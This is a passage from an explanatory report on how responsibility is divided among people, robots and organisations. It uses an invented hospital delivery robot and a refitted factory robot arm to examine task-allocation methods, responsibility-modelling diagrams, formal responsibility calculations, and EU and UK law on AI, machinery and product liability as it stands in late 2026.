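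The hospital robot doesn't fit neatly on this scale, because "fallback" covers both stopping safely and finishing the delivery. When the robot meets the bed, it stops safely without human help, much as a Level 4 car would. But the antibiotic is still in the drawer, and finishing the delivery takes the technician or a member of staff who moves the bed. Stopping may be an adequate fallback for a routine bag, but it fails a patient who needs a drug urgently, so the hospital needs to know beforehand who will fetch the medicine.

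### The objection that automation changes the work

Lists and levels both imply that a designer can move a task from a person to a machine without changing the rest of the person's job. Sidney Dekker and David Woods, who study safety and human error, criticized this assumption in 2002, calling it the "substitution myth". They argued that people and computers have no fixed strengths and weaknesses for a designer to match up, and that introducing a computer creates new human strengths and weaknesses, often unexpected ones. They recommended that developers stop asking who does what and instead work on making automation a good team player.

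In the hospital, the robot officially replaced a porter's walk, but it also created new tasks, because somebody now has to load drawers, keep corridors clear and respond to alerts. The porter may also have done work that nobody had listed, such as mentioning that a bag was for ward 4, which gave the nurse a chance to object.

The objection doesn't apply to everyone who uses levels. Parasuraman and colleagues wrote that automation "does not merely supplant but changes human activity", and that it can place new coordination demands on people. Fitts and colleagues had also seen part of the problem, since they expected pilots who relied on the autopilot to lose some of their skill at flying by hand. The trouble lies more in how designers use these schemes, because filling in a table of levels is much quicker than finding out what a porter does.

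Critics have also disputed the usual assumption that more autonomy means less human control. Jeffrey Bradshaw and colleagues argued in 2013 that a more autonomous system can need as much human control as before. The computer scientist Ben Shneiderman has proposed treating autonomy and human control as separate dimensions, so that a design can have high levels of both. For example, a delivery robot could plan its own route and still have a button that lets any nurse stop it and a screen that shows its next ward.

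But the advice to stop asking who does what is hard to follow. De Winter and Dodou point out that theories built on teamwork give no explicit answer about whether to automate a given function, and are difficult to test. The hospital still has to decide whether to buy a scanner for the label check. It needs a method for making that decision and for working out how the decision would affect everyone else's work.

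### Mapping who depends on whom

Coactive design, which Matthew Johnson and colleagues published in 2014, is an attempt at such a method. A designer lists the tasks in an activity and, for each one, rates every party twice: as a performer and as a supporter of somebody else's performance. Baber, Waterson and colleagues (2024), in *Incorporating a ‘ladder of trust’ into dynamic Allocation of Function*, set out the ratings as four colours:

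| Colour | As performer | As supporter |
|---|---|---|
| Green | Can do the task without help | Can make it more efficient |
| Yellow | Can do it, but not with complete reliability | Can make it more reliable |
| Orange | Can do part of it and needs support | Must help for it to succeed |
| Red | Cannot do it | Cannot help |

For the trip to the ward, the robot would probably be yellow as performer, because beds sometimes block its way, and the technician would be yellow as supporter. When the only way through is to move a bed, the robot and whoever is standing nearby both turn orange, because the delivery now depends on that person's help. The nurse is yellow for the label check, since tired people misread labels. The second column shows that nobody in the composite hospital supports this check, although a robot with a scanner or a tablet could. Fitts's list would assign the check to the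 nurse without showing that gap.

The designer can also use the map to consider what information each party needs. A technician who supports the robot's trip needs to know what the robot is doing and be able to redirect it. A nurse who depends on the technician's choice of route needs to know when the route has changed. Users need much the same information to meet Zafari and Koeszegi's condition for accountability, which is that they can understand, predict and influence the work. Coactive design may therefore help make later blame fairer as well as improve the work.

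Baber and colleagues turned the colours into scores, from 3 for green to 0 for red, and added them up for simulated agents that explored a maze. The "collector" and the "neutral" agent each scored 9 as performers, but only the collector could gather tokens, and the neutral agent was much better at helping the others, so the total is a poor guide to who should do a particular job. The researchers based the scores on their own assumptions, and the agents were all software, so the exercise illustrates the method but doesn't test it on people.

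The same paper suggests treating an allocation as a kind of contract between whoever performs a function and whoever the performance affects. When a mission fails, according to the paper, the whole collective shares the failure and the accountability. The contract idea is helpful for the nurse and the technician, who could agree that no robot changes its order of stops without a message to the wards. Its meaning for the robot is less clear, because a robot cannot answer for a broken agreement. Shared accountability is also of little use to a patient who wants an explanation from a particular person.

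### Moving tasks while the work goes on

In the methods described so far, the designer divides the tasks once. In dynamic role allocation, software reassigns tasks between people and robots as they work. In *Intuitive Programming, Adaptive Task Planning, and Dynamic Role Allocation in Human-Robot Collaboration*, Lagomarsino, Merlo and colleagues (2025) review methods that reassign tasks based on a person's physical load, mental load or preferences, the complexity of the task, or a combination of these. Some systems follow written rules, some search for the best arrangement by a chosen measure, and others learn from data.

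A bare version of the search looks like this:

total cost = sum of c(i, j) × x(i, j), over every task i and every worker j

Here x(i, j) is 1 if worker j does task i and 0 if not, and each task must have exactly one worker. The cost c(i, j) can combine time, strain and whatever else the designer cares about. Suppose that lifting a crate of infusion bags costs 4 for a rested nurse and 6 for a robot. The software gives the crate to the nurse. After a dozen crates its estimate of the nurse's strain has pushed the cost up to 8, and the next crate goes to the robot. (The numbers are invented.)

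Real systems estimate the demands of a task in various ways. Lagomarsino and colleagues describe one that divides the picking of parts between a person and a robot. It balances total time against strain, which it estimates from the objects' weight and height and the worker's posture, and it recalculates after every part the person picks. In another, a person and a robot hold the same tool, and sensors on the person's shoulder measure muscle fatigue. The robot follows at first and takes on more of the effort as the person tires. A third lets workers refuse tasks through an augmented-reality display, and the software becomes less likely to offer a worker a task they have repeatedly refused.

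These methods could spare people a lot of back pain, but they also pass some work from robots to people. In one planning scheme, when the robot fails at a difficult step, the software switches to a branch of the plan in which a person does it. This is sensible, though it means the person tends to receive the task after it has gone wrong.

Lagomarsino and colleagues say little about responsibility in their review. When they write of assigning "responsibility for each action", they mean who performs it, and they do not discuss who answers for a task that has just changed hands. If the robot drops the thirteenth crate, a log of the calculation would show why the robot was carrying it, but not whether the manager who approved the strain limit, the firm that wrote the cost function or the nurse who saw the crate slipping should answer for the damage. The choice of allocation method probably affects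 how hard this is to investigate. The reviewers note that written rules are easier for people to understand. An investigator can also usually find out who wrote a rule, whereas nobody wrote a preference that software learned from thousands of past shifts. The reviewers do want future systems to justify their decisions, and they describe real-world use as still at an early stage.

### Moving control of the robot

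Dynamic role allocation mostly moves tasks. Variable autonomy moves control of the robot itself. Reinmund, Salvini and colleagues (2024), in *Variable Autonomy through Responsible Robotics*, define it as an arrangement in which a robot's level of autonomy varies during operation "in response to changes in context". They reviewed 42 papers from 2010 to 2021, most often about search and rescue or military robots, and found that the systems differed in four respects. The detour past ward 5 can illustrate all of them:

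- Initiative is about who starts the change. It may be the person, the system or either. The robot sent an alert, but only the technician could change the route, so the initiative was human.
- Specificity is about what changes. Some robots switch between fully manual and fully autonomous control, while others have intermediate modes or adjust single functions. Here only the choice of route changed hands.
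- Flexibility is about when somebody fixes the changes. Designers can set them before the work starts or leave them to the moment. The technician decided on the spot.
- The trigger is the reason for the change, which may lie in the task, the operator, the robot or the surroundings. Here it was a bed.

There is some evidence that variable autonomy improves performance. In a simulated navigation task, Manolis Chiou and colleagues found that people did better when both they and the system could change the mode than when only they could. But the evidence comes from a narrow range of settings and participants. Of the 28 experiments in the review, half took place in virtual environments, and at least 11 used students from the researchers' own universities. The experiments studied only the operator's role, and not that of a nurse who waits for the bag or a visitor who meets the robot in the corridor.

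When a robot changes mode, other people need to know who is in charge. Reinmund and colleagues found few, if any, studies that connected variable autonomy with responsibility. They single out a system by Small and colleagues called Assigned Responsibility. Its designers divide a task into segments and give each one a level of autonomy before the robot starts. The robot monitors its progress and changes level as it moves from one segment to the next. Small and colleagues suggest that this reduces the operator's mental load and helps designers meet legal and ethical requirements by letting them state in advance where they will use automation.

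In this report's terms, the system assigns control. This still helps an investigator, who can look up whether the robot or the operator was supposed to be in control of a given segment. A hospital, for example, could let the robot choose its own path but require the pharmacist's approval for any change in the order of stops while it carries medicine. This arrangement is rigid, because the robot has to wait if the pharmacist is at lunch. Some systems fix the levels in advance but let the operator override them, which brings back the original difficulty whenever the operator does so.

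Reinmund and colleagues are also exploring an "ethical black box", a device like a flight recorder that would store a robot's sensor readings, movements and internal states. They want to find out how it could record changes in autonomy. The record might show that the technician took over the route at 10.42 and gave it back at 10.44. It would not settle whether those two minutes of control make the technician answerable for what happened at the bedside twenty minutes later.

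### Why a task division is not yet a responsibility assignment

When two people divide a job, they usually take on obligations to each other as well as tasks. *Designing Human-Agent Collaborations* (Cila, 2022) uses the philosopher Michael Bratman's account of shared activity to analyse an example of two flatmates who agree to clean their living room. Each flatmate is committed to the cleaning, adjusts to what the other is doing and is ready to help, for instance by lifting the sofa so that the other can vacuum under it. Because they agreed to do this together, if one of them wanders off halfway through, the other has a fair complaint.

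A robot given a task has no obligation to do it, so a delivery robot that stops in the corridor has broken no promise. Cila thinks designers should give robots abilities such as requesting and offering help. These would make a robot easier to work with but would not make it accountable for the task. If anyone is to be committed to the delivery, it has to be a person or an organisation, and a function allocation does not identify who.

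In the misdelivery case, every task was assigned to a person or the robot. The pharmacist loaded the bag, the robot drove, the technician dealt with the blocked route, and the nurse was supposed to check the label. This list covers all the work, but it leaves out whether the technician had to warn the wards about the new order of stops, who could have refused the detour, and who must explain the error to the patient.

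Two hospitals could share that list and differ on all of these points. In one, the pharmacist might be answerable for the medicine until a nurse signs for it, whatever the robot does on the way. In the other, a contract might make the support company answerable for any delivery its staff have rerouted. Duties, authority and answerability must therefore be decided separately, and these decisions can be recorded in responsibility models before the robot makes its first trip.

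## How responsibilities are assigned before a system is used

A responsibility assignment model is a diagram of who is responsible for what in a socio-technical system. Sommerville, a software engineer, designed one to help people find duties that nobody holds, duties that are wrongly assigned, and staff who have too many duties. It leaves out most details of how people work so that managers, engineers and nurses can understand it quickly.

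### What the diagram contains

Organisations usually describe consequential responsibility in broad terms, as when they make a security officer responsible for the security of a building. Nobody can check a statement this vague, so the modeller restates it as goals. The model has five elements:

- A goal is a state that somebody must achieve or maintain, for example that no unauthorised person enters a controlled area. Each goal carries a consequential responsibility. Large goals break down into sub-goals, and different people may answer for these.
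- Evidence shows what the holder did to meet the goal. For building security it includes door logs and reports of unlocked windows.
- A process is work that serves a goal, such as checking the doors every two hours. Each process carries a causal responsibility, and many processes also produce evidence.
- An agent is whoever or whatever holds a responsibility. A machine can be the agent for a process but not for a goal.
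- An authority judges whether the holder met the responsibility.

Lines connect each goal to the agent responsible for it and to the processes that serve it. Lines also connect each process to the agent that performs it, with a filled square for normal circumstances and an empty square for exceptions.

Sommerville's smallest example is a diagram of responsibilities in an investment club. Alan, the treasurer, is accountable to the members for the club's money and gives them a monthly report as evidence. Bob, the chairman, may also buy and sell shares, and Claire supplies the prices for the report. The diagram doesn't show who writes the report if Alan is away or how Alan and Bob coordinate their trades. Once the members notice these gaps, they can decide whether to accept them instead of leaving the matter to chance.

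### Joint, divided and delegated responsibility

Sommerville distinguishes three ways for agents to share a responsibility. In joint responsibility, the agents decide among themselves how to meet it, like three colleagues who produce a newsletter. In divided responsibility, a rule assigns it to different agents in different circumstances. For example, a junior doctor on night duty treats most patients who get worse but must hand over difficult cases to a more experienced doctor. In delegated responsibility, the holder passes on some of the work but still answers for it, and normally becomes the authority for that part. A university admissions officer, for example, may keep the unusual cases and let a secretary decide on applicants with standard qualifications.

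The hospital robot's work involves joint, divided and delegated responsibilities. Two nurses are jointly responsible for emptying the drawer, because they have agreed that whoever is free will do it. The robot and the remote technician divide responsibility for navigation, with the technician taking over when something blocks the way. The pharmacist has delegated the carrying to the robot.

When people share a responsibility, each may wait for someone else to act. Ramduny-Ellis and Dix (2006), in *Modelling in Practice*, applied Sommerville's notation to the production of the book that contains both their chapter and his. When a deadline approached, an editor emailed all the authors a list showing who had and hadn't sent in a synopsis. Ramduny-Ellis and Dix suggest that people in a group may not feel an obligation until everyone can see whether they have met it. This is an impression from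 a single project, but a hospital could apply the idea cheaply by using a ward screen to show that a bag is still in the drawer.

### Six ways an assignment can fail

Sommerville uses the term "responsibility vulnerability" for a state of the system in which somebody may fail to meet a responsibility and the wider system may fail as a result. He lists six types:

| Vulnerability | Meaning | How to look for it |
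|---|---|---|
| Unassigned | No agent holds the responsibility | Check every duty for a holder, especially in exceptional situations |
| Duplicated | Several agents each believe they hold it, and all act | Look for duties that partly overlap |
| Uncommunicated | A role holds it, but nobody has told the person in that role | Go through the diagram with the people named in it |
| Misassigned | The holder lacks the competence or resources | Ask holders whether they can actually do it |
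| Overloaded | The holder cannot meet all their responsibilities | Put the diagrams together and add up each role's duties |
| Fragile | Nobody can take over if the holder is unavailable | Check that critical duties have more than one agent |

Some of these warning signs may be harmless. Baxter and Sommerville (2011), in *Responsibility Modelling for Resilience*, note that a duplicated responsibility can be a useful backup if the second agent knows when and how to act. People also find ways around misassigned duties. Baxter and Sommerville add a seventh type, conflicting responsibilities, which arises when one person has several roles. For example, someone who must both deliver a project on time and certify that the team tested it properly has a reason to certify too early.

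The researchers' best example is a flood plan for Carlisle, in the north of England. When they drew the plan as a diagram, they found that it required someone to collect information about evacuees but did not specify whether the police, the district council or somebody else should do it. Such gaps are easy to miss when several organisations work together, because each can assume that another has the job.

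### The hospital robot in full

Sommerville suggests building a model by identifying the agents, asking them what they are responsible for, and then working out goals, evidence and processes. The modeller draws the consequential and causal responsibilities separately and checks that they are consistent.

In the composite hospital, whose details are invented, the main goal is that every patient gets the right medicine on time. It has three sub-goals: the right medicine leaves the pharmacy, it reaches the right ward in time, and the right patient receives it. The head of pharmacy is the authority for the first two and the nursing manager for the third. The hospital manager has authority over the support company through its contract. The table shows the assignment before the misdelivery.

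| Duty | Who does it | Who answers for it | Evidence | Backup |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Load the medicine and enter the ward | Pharmacist | Pharmacist | Loading record | Second pharmacist |
| Carry the medicine | Robot | Pharmacist | Travel log | Porter |
| Decide who can open the drawers | Hospital manager | Hospital manager | History of badge settings | Deputy manager |
| Choose a new route and order of stops | Remote technician | Support company | Route log | Second technician |
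| Move an obstacle | Nearest hospital employee | Hospital manager | None | Any other employee |
| Tell wards about a new order of stops | Nobody | Nobody | None | None |
| Rescue an urgent medicine from a stopped robot | Pharmacist on duty | Pharmacist on duty | Handover note | None |
| Check the label against the wristband | Nurse | Nurse | Signature on the drug chart | None |

No one is responsible for warning the wards when a technician changes the order of stops. The hospital can fix this by making the support company responsible for the warning and having the software message the wards whenever the order changes. The message log then serves as evidence that the warnings were sent, and the technician phones the ward if a message fails.

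The choice of stops is assigned to the wrong person, because the technician can reroute a robot but lacks the information to judge which stops are safe. The hospital could require the pharmacist to approve every change, but this would delay deliveries whenever the pharmacist was busy. It would probably be better to have each drawer open only at the ward the pharmacist entered. The manager's wider badge access could then stay, so nurses could still cover both wards. A poor choice of stops would make a bag late but would not give it to the wrong person.

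Rescuing an urgent medicine is unreliable when it depends on one pharmacist. A second pharmacist could be allowed to do it too, but if one sends a porter to the robot while the other prepares a replacement bag, the patient could get two doses. The hospital therefore also needs a rule for when the second pharmacist steps in, and nobody should send a replacement before locking the original in its drawer.

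The support contract depends on hospital staff to move obstacles, but no one has told them that this is their job. The hospital can assign the task to a specific role on each shift and include it in the training for that role.

If the same bed blocked the corridor after these repairs, the technician would send the robot past ward 5, and both wards would receive a message. The drawer would stay shut at ward 5, and the antibiotic would reach ward 4 late. The nurse's label check would still have no backup, but it would no longer be the only protection against a wrong stop.

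The hospital could ask a second nurse to repeat the check, but remedies like this can overload staff. *What's my role?* extends responsibility modelling to systems with AI components and applies it to a tool the researchers were developing to predict complications in people with type 2 diabetes. They went through the tool's responsibility model with guidewords such as "missing", "late" and "conflict", and proposed a remedy for each problem. Many of the remedies gave the clinician more to do, such as discussing the prediction with the patient or following up patients to see whether the tool had been right. The researchers recognised that this could lengthen consultations and leave the clinician bearing more risk. A bedside scanner might be a better backup than a second nurse if it saves more time than it takes.

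### Negotiation and renegotiation

Sommerville describes negotiation as the stage of specification and design when designers and stakeholders decide how to distribute a system's responsibilities. Their decisions depend on the organisation's structure and politics as well as on technical considerations. In the hospital, the pharmacy would want strict locks, the manager would want nurses to cover two wards, and the support company would want freedom to reroute. Locking each drawer to its destination gives all three most of what they want but makes some deliveries late.

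Renegotiation happens when the people in a system change this distribution after the system is in use. The diagram helps explain why causal responsibilities are easier to renegotiate. If a porter takes over moving beds from a nurse, one line moves, while the goal, the authority and the person who answers for the result stay the same. Moving a consequential responsibility affects more people. The new holder has to accept the possible blame and needs access to the evidence, and the authority has to know whom to question. If the new holder works for another organisation, the contract must also change. Sommerville warns that such contracts are often vague or merely implicit, so a court may have to settle who was responsible, usually after something has gone wrong.

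In Technology and Society's *Recommendations for Future Development of Artificial Agents* (2017), Deborah Johnson and Merel Noorman argue that early design decisions can rule out later assignments of responsibility. For instance, a hospital cannot hold a technician responsible for changing a robot's route if the robot keeps no record of who changed it. Johnson and Noorman use a telemedicine robot to show how many people have duties before the first patient sees it. Engineers must test it adequately, hospital representatives must check before buying it that it fits existing procedures, and the hospital must train its operators.

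### Software that works out who can act

With a diagram, people have to notice the gaps themselves. Some computer scientists want software to help find them. Yazdanpanah, Gerding and colleagues (2022), in *Reasoning about responsibility in autonomous systems*, argue that autonomous systems should be able to work out who can take on a future task and who was responsible for a past failure. They do not propose that machines should be liable.

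*Multiagent Task Coordination as Task Allocation Plus Task Responsibility* (Yazdanpanah, Dastani and colleagues, 2020) sets out an earlier method for this, called TasCore. It starts with a list of goals and a mathematical model of the situation. The model contains the possible states of the world, the actions available to each agent in each state, the result of every combination of actions, and the states that each agent cannot tell apart. For each goal, the software looks for a group of agents that can guarantee it whatever everyone else does, and that contains no smaller group able to do the same. The group's plan must be "uniform", which means that each agent acts the same way in any states it cannot tell apart. For example, a plan does not count if it depends on a technician knowing what is in a drawer that the technician cannot see into.

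In one example, parents planning a family picnic want their children Alex, Bob and Cathy to arrange food, get to the picnic spot and keep it tidy. Alex and Bob can guarantee the food together but not alone, so they get that task. If the family arrives and there is no food, the software checks who had the task and finds the pair responsible. It then assigns half the responsibility to each of them, because their contributions were symmetrical, and none to Cathy.

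The shares come from the Shapley value, a formula from game theory:

an agent's share = orders in which the agent completes a capable group ÷ all possible orders

An invented hospital case shows how the shares can differ. It uses the definition of responsibility after the event from *Strategic Responsibility Under Imperfect Information* (Yazdanpanah, Dastani and colleagues, 2019). A group is responsible for a bad outcome if it could have prevented it at some earlier point, given what its members knew, and no smaller group within it could have.

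Suppose a robot stops with a bag of urgently needed medicine inside. Getting the bag out requires a code from the pharmacist and help from either the technician or the nurse. Nobody acts, and the patient gets the medicine too late. The pharmacist and either the technician or the nurse could together have prevented the delay.

The three people can join a group one at a time in six possible orders. The pharmacist completes a capable group in the four orders where someone else joins first. The technician and the nurse each do so in only one order, when they join second, after the pharmacist. The shares are therefore 4/6 for the pharmacist and 1/6 each for the other two.

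Before buying the robot, the hospital could do this calculation to see how much depends on one person. If a second pharmacist also has the code, each of the four people gets a share of 1/4. This fits the 2022 paper's suggestion that engineers could use such shares to measure resilience, because a system with only one responsible agent for a task has no backup.

However, the shares measure only the power to prevent an outcome, which is part of what people mean by responsibility. The 2019 paper discusses an old puzzle about a traveller with two enemies. One poisons the traveller's water and the other later empties the canteen, so the traveller dies of thirst. Neither enemy could have saved the traveller alone, but both together could, so each gets a share of 1/2. According to the paper, the enemy who emptied the canteen is the only cause under a causal theory by Hana Chockler and Joseph Halpern.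 *A Game-Theoretic Account of Responsibility Allocation* (Baier, Funke and Majumdar, 2021) defines two kinds of responsibility, one that depends on what the players knew and one that covers players who caused the result, possibly without knowing it. An investigator who wants a number from the software must therefore choose a definition first.

The method also needs a lot of information. TasCore assumes complete knowledge of what each agent can do and know, and it leaves out their preferences, so it can't account for a nurse's good reason to do something else first. The 2019 version assumes a judge who knows everything that happened, and its calculations can take a lot of computing power as the model grows. Both papers prove theorems and work through small invented cases, but neither tests the method on a hospital ward.

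Newer work deals with uncertain outcomes. Gladyshev, Alechina and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning About Responsibility for Taking Risks*, add probabilities to the logic and prove that a computer can check its statements efficiently. *Counterfactual Reasoning for Causal Responsibility Attribution in Probabilistic Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) covers agents that weigh their expected reward against the responsibility they may incur. Such a delivery robot might avoid a crowded corridor even when the corridor is the fastest route.

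### What the models miss

Sommerville's main case study, of how a British hospital found beds for new patients, shows how far formal duties can differ from practice. A bed manager was responsible for finding beds, an admissions secretary allocated them from a database, and ward nurses had to update the database whenever a patient left. The database was rarely accurate, because nurses often delayed updates to care for patients and sometimes withheld them on purpose. If the database showed a free bed, the hospital might give it to someone else and cancel a planned operation, such as an elderly patient's knee replacement. Nurses who knew the patient therefore kept the bed off the system until the patient arrived.

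The bed manager, a former nurse, knew about this and did not see it as a problem. When the database showed no free beds, she phoned or visited the wards and discussed with the nurses whether to release any bed she found. A diagram drawn from job descriptions would have shown a clear duty and who held it. It would also have suggested the wrong fix, since even the hospital's administrators accepted that the nurses' judgement often produced the best balance.

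The researchers learned this through ethnography, which involves observing people at work over a long period. Sommerville considers it the best way to find out who is really responsible for what, but accepts that most projects have neither the time nor the money for it. Asking people is less reliable, because they may forget some of their responsibilities or find them hard to describe. Documents can be worse. Ramduny-Ellis and Dix first tried to model the failure of a computer system at the London Ambulance Service from the official inquiry's report. The report listed many failings by managers, but it did not describe the work in enough detail to show who was responsible for what.

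A model of responsibility depends heavily on whom the modeller consults. Ramduny-Ellis and Dix warn that no account of responsibility is neutral, and Sommerville notes that many organisations would rather hide who would take the blame. Baxter and Sommerville take finished diagrams back to the stakeholders for correction, but this helps only the people the modeller has counted as stakeholders. *What's my role?* leaves the pedestrian out of its model of a fatal crash because the pedestrian had no task in the system. The visitor who moved the bed in the hospital would be left out for the same reason.

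Exceptions are another weakness, because the notation has a symbol for them but somebody has to think of each one. Guidewords help by prompting the modeller to ask, for every duty, what would happen if its holder were late or did only half of it. It is hard to say how many problems this catches. *What's my role?* relies partly on expert and peer review to check its method. It notes that revisiting a model after a real accident would be a stronger test, but that arranging an accident would be unethical.

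Sommerville defends the models on the grounds that they mainly support discussion. Much of their value comes from drawing them, because people discover misunderstandings and can settle them immediately. A diagram therefore needs to be accurate when the organisation is planning a change, and it matters less if it is out of date at other times. This is a good defence of the Carlisle diagram, which was useful as soon as it exposed the missing duty.

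The case for a responsibility diagram is weaker if the diagram becomes an official record. *What's my role?* proposes including responsibility models in the safety case, the documented argument that a system is acceptably safe, and suggests that they could also serve as a defence after an accident. But a nurse who expects lawyers to read the diagram may be less willing to admit that staff sometimes skip the label check. A hospital could keep its working diagram separate from the official one, but the two would probably come to differ.

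## How the law assigns responsibility to makers, operators and users

Statutes assign duties to roles such as manufacturer, employer or keeper of a vehicle, and anyone who fits the definition has those duties. A hospital cannot remove them by redrawing its own responsibility diagram. Some duties, such as a maker's duty to assess risks before selling a machine, apply before anything goes wrong. Liability rules determine who pays after an injury. Much of this law is changing, and several of the most important rules for robots have passed but do not yet apply.

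### What applies in December 2026

The EU's AI Act of 2024 keeps its strictest rules for "high-risk" systems. The first of these rules were due to apply in August 2026, but in July *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed them because technical standards and national authorities were not ready. Other laws are close to taking effect.

| Law | Position in early December 2026 |
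|---|---|
| AI Act, high-risk uses listed in Annex III | Applies from 2 December 2027 |
| AI Act, high-risk AI in regulated products (Annex I) | Applies from 2 August 2028 |
| EU Machinery Regulation | Applies from 20 January 2027; the Machinery Directive of 2006 applies until then |
| New AI requirements within the Machinery Regulation | Must apply by 2 August 2028 |
| New EU Product Liability Directive | Covers products that reach the market or enter service after 9 December 2026 |
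| UK Automated Vehicles Act 2024 | Passed; the government plans to have the full scheme running in the second half of 2027 |
| Germany's law on autonomous driving | In force since July 2021 |

Two identical robots can therefore fall under different rules if a factory buys one in November 2026 and the other in February 2027.

### Oversight under the AI Act

The AI Act divides duties mainly between a provider, which develops an AI system and markets it under its own name, and a deployer, which uses the system in its work. The AI Act Service Desk's *Article 14*, part of the European Commission's online guide, gives the current rule on human oversight, which requires providers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively. Providers can build oversight measures into the system, specify measures for the deployer to carry out, or both. Overseers must be able to understand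 the system's limits, interpret its output and remain aware that they may rely on it too much. They must also be able to override the system and stop it safely. These abilities closely match the knowledge and control conditions for blame.

Under the AI Act Service Desk's *Article 26*, the deployer must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. A hospital that made a pharmacist oversee such a system without letting the pharmacist overrule it would probably breach this rule. The deployer must also follow the instructions, keep the logs it controls for at least six months and tell workers before it uses the system at their workplace. If it has reason to think the system is dangerous even when staff follow the instructions, it must stop using the system and inform the provider and the authorities.

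An essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, *The EU AI Act looks to implement human oversight*, objects that there is no evidence such oversight works. The Act does recognise the danger of over-reliance, but an overseer who knows about it may still miss errors.

### Which robots are covered

Jones Day's *Draft EU Guidelines Clarify When AI Systems Are High-Risk* (2026) describes two ways an AI system can be high-risk. It is high-risk if it is a regulated product, or a safety component of one, that needs an independent assessment before sale. It is also high-risk if it has one of the sensitive uses listed in Annex III, unless it poses no significant risk.

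The Omnibus narrowed the meaning of "safety component". AI that serves only convenience or efficiency no longer counts, unless its failure would endanger health or safety. Software that picks a delivery robot's shortest route would normally be excluded, while a camera system that stops the robot when someone steps in front of it would still count. EUROGIP's *Machinery Regulation 2023/1230* (2026) gives similar examples, including anti-collision devices and vision systems that detect people.

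Articles 14, 25 and 26 of the AI Act will not directly bind the makers and users of most factory arms and delivery robots. These robots are machinery, which the European Union moved to a part of the Act's annex where only a few provisions apply. The Commission must instead add requirements to the Machinery Regulation that reflect the Act's rules on design, including Article 14, and the provider's duties on quality management, logs, monitoring after sale and incident reports. These requirements need not reflect Articles 25 and 26. Makers of machinery with high-risk AI should therefore eventually have to build in means of oversight, but an employer's duties to people who work beside a robot arm will still come mainly from workplace safety law.

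Medical devices remain under the full high-risk rules, so a hospital with an AI-controlled surgical robot would usually have to comply with Article 26 from August 2028. Cars have their own safety legislation. Annex III also covers software that allocates tasks to workers according to their behaviour or personal traits. This might well include some of the role-allocation systems that Lagomarsino and colleagues reviewed, which move work between a person and a robot as the person tires. If so, the AI Act would apply fully to that software from December 2027, even though it would not apply fully to the robot.

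### When a user becomes a maker

Makers cannot foresee everything that customers will do to a robot. The AI Act, the Machinery Regulation and the new Product Liability Directive therefore each give a maker's duties to the person who makes a "substantial modification" to a product, though they use different tests for what counts as one.

SpringLex's *Article 25 Responsibilities along the AI value chain* reproduces the AI Act's definition of a substantial modification. The change must come after the system reached the market, and the provider must not have planned for it in the original conformity assessment, the formal check against the legal requirements. It must also affect the system's compliance or alter its intended purpose. Changes from a system's continued learning in use do not count if the provider determined and assessed them in advance, according to a recital that DATUREX, a German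 data-protection firm, reprints.

Under the AI Act Service Desk's *Article 25*, a person or company becomes the provider of a high-risk system if they substantially modify it, sell it under their own name, or give an ordinary AI system a new purpose that makes it high-risk. The original provider then stops being the provider of that particular system, but must still give the new provider technical documentation, explain known limitations and failure modes, and allow access for testing. This duty doesn't apply if the original provider clearly specified that its system must not be turned into a high-risk one.

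The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2023/1230* (2023), the Machinery Regulation, has a narrower test. A modification is substantial if all of these conditions hold:

- Somebody changes the machine, physically or digitally, after it has reached the market or entered service.
- The manufacturer did not foresee or plan the change.
- The change affects safety by creating a new hazard or increasing an existing risk.
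- The machine now needs either new guards or protective devices that require changes to its safety control system, or extra measures to keep it stable or strong enough.

A change can make a robot more dangerous without meeting the last condition. If a factory speeds up a robot arm and the existing fence still protects everyone, the factory might not be treated as a manufacturer. But the test depends on what protection the machine needs, so leaving out a necessary safety scanner does not exempt the factory.

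The Product Liability Directive uses the relevant safety law's test for whether a modification is substantial. Where safety law sets no threshold, a modification is substantial if it changes the product's original performance, purpose or type in a way the manufacturer did not foresee in its risk assessment, and also changes the hazard or raises the risk. Anyone who substantially modifies a product outside the original manufacturer's control, and then sells it or puts it into service, counts as its manufacturer. That person is strictly liable for injuries caused by a defect, meaning the victim need not prove carelessness, but has a defence if the defect is in a part the modification did not affect.

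Under the AI Act, a third party who substantially modifies a system takes over the provider's role. Under the Product Liability Directive, that party can become liable as well, but the original manufacturer remains liable for defects that were already there. If both are liable for the same injury, the victim can claim the full amount from either, and the two can then dispute their shares.

### Why the integrator answers for the application

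Before a robot arm can do useful work, someone has to attach a gripper, program a task and decide where people may stand. Under EU machinery law, an arm without a specific application is usually "partly completed machinery", and whoever assembles the finished robot cell is the manufacturer of that cell.

ISO 10218, the main international safety standard for industrial robots, divides responsibility similarly. Part 1 of the 2025 edition covers the robot, including its stopping functions and the information its maker must supply. Part 2 covers the application, which includes the robot, tool, workpiece, task and surroundings. The integrator assesses the risks of the whole application, chooses the protective measures and checks that they work.

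The 2025 edition also no longer treats robots themselves as "collaborative", only applications. An arm that stops at a light touch may be safe when handing someone a sponge but dangerous when holding a knife. The standard includes limits on the force and pressure of contact with different parts of the body, but the maker of an arm sold without a tool cannot verify that these limits will be met when it doesn't know which tool will be attached.

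Whoever does this work is the integrator, whether a specialist firm or the factory's own engineers. ISO standards are not laws, and companies can show in other ways that their machines are safe. In practice, though, an integrator that ignored ISO 10218 would find it hard to justify that choice after an injury.

### A refitted robot arm

Suppose a factory bought a robot cell in 2025. The arm lifts metal castings behind a fence, and a camera system slows it when someone approaches the gate. In March 2027 the factory's engineers remove one side of the fence so that a worker can stand beside the arm. They also fit a longer gripper and retrain the camera system on pictures of their own staff, nearly all of which show people standing upright. A month later a worker crouches to pick up a dropped casting, the camera system does not recognise the worker as a person, and the arm breaks the worker's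 shoulder.

The Machinery Regulation will apply by then. The refit is both physical and digital, so the first two conditions hold if neither the arm maker nor the integrator planned for it. Standing within reach of the arm is a new hazard, and without the fence the cell needs another protective device connected to its safety controls. The modification is therefore substantial, and the factory becomes the manufacturer of the machinery whose safety it has affected.

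| Duty | Before the refit | After the refit |
|---|---|---|
| Design the arm safely and give accurate information about it | Arm maker | Arm maker, for the arm as delivered |
| Assess the risks of the cell and declare that it meets the law | Integrator | Factory, for the machinery the refit affects |
| Keep the technical documents for the cell | Integrator | Integrator for the original cell, factory for the new one |
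| Train staff, inspect equipment and organise safe work | Factory, as employer | Factory, as employer |
| Follow training and take reasonable care | Worker | Worker |
| Pay for injuries from a defect | Arm maker and integrator, for what they supplied | Factory for what it changed, arm maker and integrator for defects already present |

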